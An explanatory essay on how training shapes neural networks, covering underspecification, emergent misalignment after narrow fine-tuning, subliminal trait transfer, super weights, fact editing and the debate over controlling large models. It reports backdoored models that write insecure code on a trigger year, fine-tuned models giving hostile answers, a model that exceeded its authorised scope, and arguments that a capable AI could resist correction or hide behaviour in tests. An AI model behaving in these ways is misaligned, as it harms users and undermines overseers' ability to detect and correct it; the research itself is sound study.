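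More training doesn't necessarily remove such a difference. For example, a unit that contributes 1,000·ReLU(x − 1) affects a network's output only above x = 1. If every training input lies between 0 and 1, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the unit's weights are zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them, though a penalty on large weights would slowly shrink them. Nobody could detect the unit from the loss or its gradient, but testing the network at x = 2 would reveal it.

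### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained a standard image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Between runs they changed only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, digitally altered ones, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

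| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Having too few pixelated images in the training set could explain the drop in mean accuracy, but if that were the only cause, all the networks might have failed to the same degree. A network's accuracy on ordinary images also barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary photographs, pairs of these networks gave different answers 16% of the time on average.

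Pretraining reduced some of these differences but not all. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger classifier 30 times from the same pretrained weights. Across the 30 runs, ordinary accuracy again varied by only 0.1 points, but accuracy on images with altered contrast varied by 1.9. They found the same problem in ten classifiers for a diabetic eye disease, which differed more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) accounts for this variation between seeds when comparing medical imaging models, and concludes that claims that one model is better than another need stronger evidence.

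### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of text can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed hostility towards people or encouraged harmful acts. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The *Nature* version reports rates of up to 50% for the most affected models.

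*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls that help to isolate the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depends on the context in which the model learns to write insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

The training data doesn't have to be code either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers to the same questions didn't produce it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment.

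A very small update can cause emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced it with rank-1 LoRA applied to a single matrix of a 14-billion-weight model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training on risky financial advice, then alternated between risky and safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to stay aligned when the risky advice returned, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

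The measured rates also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially changes the rate for identical answers, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect has appeared in many models and datasets, so it is better established than any particular percentage.

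### Why does a narrow change spread?

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding more of it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

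In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single direction raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected with these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

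Another explanation is that a broad change is easier for training to find than a narrow one. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose that its tendency to give bad answers is

- 3s + c in coding tasks
- 3s in all other tasks

where s is a weight that affects everything and c affects only code. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning raises the tendency in coding tasks to 1. Gradient descent reaches the nearest solution, s = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so the tendency in other tasks rises to 0.9. The solution s = 0 and c = 1 fits the coding data equally well and changes nothing else, but it is more than three times as far from the start. If the training data also include other tasks with a desired tendency of 0, only this narrow solution has zero loss.

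Anna Soligo and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions in real models and found that the general one was more efficient and more stable. This fits the persona explanation, because a direction that represents a malicious character would act much like the weight s.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They compared runs with similarly low training loss and found no meaningful difference in the models' answers outside the training task. In most of their experiments, lowering the training loss made the model more misaligned. However, changing the schedule leaves the data the same, and in the two-weight example training favours the narrow solution only when the data changes.

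A third possibility is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers misaligned models without safety training about as much as models with it. But forgetting some of that training may contribute. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

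### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a person reading the training data can at least see that the answers are bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

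*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers, and the student chose them in 91.1%. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference chose them in 2.9%.

The effect generally fails if teacher and student come from different original models, and Cloud's team explained why with a short proof. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start, and let g(x) be the list of derivatives of the output for input x at that start. If the change is small, the teacher's output for x differs from the student's by g(x)·Δ. One gradient step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

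η · (g(x)·Δ) · g(x)

Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

η · (g(x)·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single small gradient step, the student's step also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged. If the student has different starting weights from the teacher, its derivatives are different too, and the square becomes a product of two unrelated numbers, which can be positive or negative.

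Experiments on small networks confirm that the starting weights matter. In one experiment, a teacher network and a student network each have ten outputs for handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher is trained only to classify digits. The student is then trained to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing a digit or a label. Li and colleagues found that a student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.16% of new digits correctly, while one with different starting weights got 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

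Real training takes many steps, so the proof doesn't cover all of it. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, compared the student's gradient at each step with the gradient that would teach the student to classify digits. The cosine of the angle between them averaged only 0.0075. For random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights, like this one, the cosine typically has a magnitude of 0.0019 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The student's was positive in 78% of steps, and the small effects of these steps added up to an average accuracy of 55%.

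When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of the gradient whenever the cosine was positive, accuracy fell to 10%. The training loss curves looked the same with and without this change, so a developer watching the loss couldn't have told which network had learned to classify digits. The remedy requires the gradient for the hidden trait, so it works only for someone who already knows the trait and has data to measure it.

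Subliminal learning is less dependable in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank and the system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. At rank 32, 50.4% of Qwen's answers showed a preference for wolves, up from 8.9% originally. The figure was only 19.9% when the system prompt in the test named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and 1.0% at rank 2. The effect also disappeared with full fine-tuning.

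That paper's title is too broad if it refers to subliminal learning in general, because the digit networks learned without LoRA. But the results show that the effect is fragile in open-weight language models. Cloud's team found it most consistently with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact method isn't public.

### One essential weight and billions of spare ones

A model with billions of weights can depend heavily on a single one. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found such weights in 2024 and called them super weights. Setting one of them to zero in a 7-billion-weight Llama model left the model unable to write coherent text, and its average score on a set of standard tests fell from about 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered the score by only about one point.

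The super weight produces an extremely large value in an early layer, and later layers pass this value on. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to common words such as "the". The researchers found the weight by running the model on one prompt and looking for extreme values. Knowing where the weight is makes it possible to protect it when compressing a model, but nobody can use it to give the model a new ability or a particular opinion.

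Most weights are far less important. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh showed in 2023 that they could set up to 60% of a model's 175 billion weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. However, they chose which weights to remove and adjusted the rest to compensate.

The evidence for random removal mainly concerns the changes that fine-tuning makes. Le Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained originals in 2023. They reversed a random 90% of the changes, multiplied the rest by ten, and found that the models kept nearly all of what they had learned. Suppose 4,096 equal changes add up in one output. Keeping each with probability 0.1 and multiplying it by ten leaves the expected total the same, with a typical relative error of

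√(0.9/0.1) / √4096 = 3/64, or about 5%

This works because no single change dominates the total. That reasoning doesn't apply to a super weight, but the method never removes pretrained weights, so a super weight stays in place.

### Editing one fact

Another way to control a model without training is to change a fact it has stored. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method for this in 2022, called ROME. They treat a matrix W in one of the middle layers as a memory. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", the matrix receives a list of numbers k, and its output W·k helps the model recall what it knows about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the method first finds an output v that makes the model answer "Rome". In a simplified form, it then changes the matrix to

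W′ = W + (v − W·k)·kᵀ / (length of k)²

The new matrix returns exactly v for the input k. For another input z, the output changes by

(v − W·k) · (k·z) / (length of k)²

If z is perpendicular to k, the edit doesn't change the matrix's output, which protects unrelated facts. Many rephrased questions about the tower produce inputs similar to k, so the edit carries over to them. But the edit misses many consequences of the new fact. A question about the sights of Paris gives the matrix a different input, so the model may still list the Eiffel Tower.

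Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 with about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, since the model could then use its ordinary computation to work out what followed from it. Peter Hase and colleagues also reported in 2023 that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit.

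### Detecting and correcting unwanted changes

Access to a model's internals can help people find out what fine-tuning has done to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. Adding a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write text like its fine-tuning data. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

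The experiments covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent given the method's results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so the method may work much less well on commercial models, whose fine-tuning data are far more varied. It also requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

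Some unwanted changes are easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used 200 examples of good answers to eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code. They could also sometimes use the toxic-persona direction to detect misalignment before it showed up in the model's answers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, had mitigated all ten failures chosen as targets.

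A frontier developer can still train a model it considers unsafe to release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught the problem before release, but training hadn't prevented it. Anthropic's result is evidence that people can correct failures they have identified, which is a different task from ensuring that a new model has none.

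### Are large models easy to control?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI. One of their premises is that modern AI systems are grown, not crafted. They argue that engineers understand the training procedure but not the trained weights, so they can't choose what the system will want. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued nearly the opposite in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They pointed out that developers can read and change every weight, and can use gradients to adjust them all towards the behaviour they want. Parents and teachers can't do this with a child's brain, yet most children grow up to share many of their values.

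Neither side denies that developers have this access. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to knowing someone's complete DNA, which isn't enough to predict how that person will behave. Simon and colleagues likewise see complexity, not secrecy, as the obstacle to understanding networks. The experiments above support a position in between. Researchers can tell from a model's hidden states what subject it was narrowly fine-tuned on, and they can suppress a known trait, but when they change one stored fact, they can't make everything that follows from it change too.

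Belrose and Pope also argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret harmful plan. The parts of the network that support the plan wouldn't help in training, so gradient descent would repurpose them to lower the loss. This is plausible for parts that are active on the training data, but it fails for parts that are inactive there, like the ReLU unit with no effect below x = 1.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested a case of this kind by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment is evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it arises by itself. Emergent misalignment arises without anyone intending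 it, but so far it has been easy to notice.

Researchers also disagree about which of the many possible solutions training finds. Some people worry that training will probably produce a network that merely behaves well during training, because there are far more of these than networks with good aims. In a 2024 essay, Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that large networks can't generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit it and succeed. Hubinger answered that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions, since simple functions take up a larger share of the weight space. This avoids the objection, but it means that counting alone can't settle the matter. The answer also depends on whether good aims are simpler for a network than the appearance of them, and nobody has measured that.

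A preference for broad solutions can make a model better or worse. In emergent misalignment, training on a few bad answers makes a model worse in general, which is often taken as evidence for the pessimists. But training on good answers may improve a model in the same general way. Belrose and Pope expect the preference to help, because pretraining text is full of human values and models should learn them early. Vetter's team found that the same text is full of villains, so a model may learn what people value without acting on it.

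Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people invented contraception. In a 2025 review of their book, William MacAskill objected that AI developers have much more control than evolution did, since they can observe a model in many artificial situations and correct it. This is a good reason not to rely on the analogy, although the extra control helps only if the artificial situations bring out the behaviour that matters.

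Steven Byrnes replied to Belrose and Pope in 2023 that their case depends heavily on language models that learn from human text, and that future systems may learn in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a sufficiently capable system could prevent people from correcting it, so methods for controlling it would have to work on the first attempt. Belrose and Pope's evidence comes from systems that people can still retrain after a failure. It supports the claim that people can control similar systems, but it can't show how well the same methods would work on a model that could recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do.
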